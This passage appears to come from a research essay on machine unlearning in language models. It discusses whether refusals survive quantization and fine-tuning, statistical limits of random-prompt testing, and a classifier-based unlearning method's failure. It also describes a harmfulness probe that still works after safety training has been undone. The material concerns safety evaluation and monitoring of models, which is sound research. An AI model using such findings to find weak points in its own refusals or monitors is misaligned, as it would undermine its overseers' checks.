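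Researchers have paid less attention here to retained behaviour in unlearned models than to forgotten material. MANSU enlarges weight changes so that the forgetting survives quantization, but this doesn't show whether refusals survive it. Duan's results suggest that quantization disturbs most internal signals only slightly, so fine-tuning is probably the greater risk. Because fine-tuning is also a risk for models that have never unlearned anything, the useful comparison is between the original and unlearned models after the same fine-tuning. A larger drop in the unlearned model would be evidence that its retained behaviour had become more fragile.

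### When a changed mechanism is harmless, and an unchanged one is not

If a new head copies "Mary" exactly as the old one did, users have no reason to care, and claims about behaviour alone may be unaffected. Moving the same mechanism to different components matters mainly to people who work with particular parts of the model, for example to monitor one head or edit one layer.

Broad testing can support some safety claims even if the model's mechanism has changed. If a developer draws n prompts at random from real use and finds no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, whatever circuits the model uses. For 3,000 prompts, the limit is 0.1%. But a model that answers a million prompts a day could still fail on a thousand of them, and the limit no longer holds once users' prompts change. Evidence about mechanisms is most useful for rare inputs and future uses,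 which random samples often miss.

An unchanged mechanism does not prove safety either. ECO, an unlearning method that Thaker and colleagues tested, leaves the model's weights unchanged. It uses a classifier to recognise questions about forgotten material and distorts the model's input when it detects one. Every retained circuit is still in place, yet the method did much worse on questions about retained material when they were paired with questions about forgotten material. The fault was in the classifier, which a comparison of the original and unlearned models' circuits would not include.

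Internal signals can survive even when the behaviour they should support fails. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), a frozen harmfulness probe still reached an AUC between 0.824 and 0.942 on models whose safety training no longer worked, although a baseline using only the prompt's words reached 0.813.

An intact mechanism is sometimes the problem. *Position* describes a hypothetical developer who trained a model on mathematical solutions without permission and must now remove their influence. The unlearned model no longer answers the questions in that dataset but still solves many other hard problems. If a model retrained without the solutions could not solve those problems, the surviving skill is part of what the developer promised to remove. Finding that the skill still runs on its original circuit would then be evidence that the unlearning had failed.
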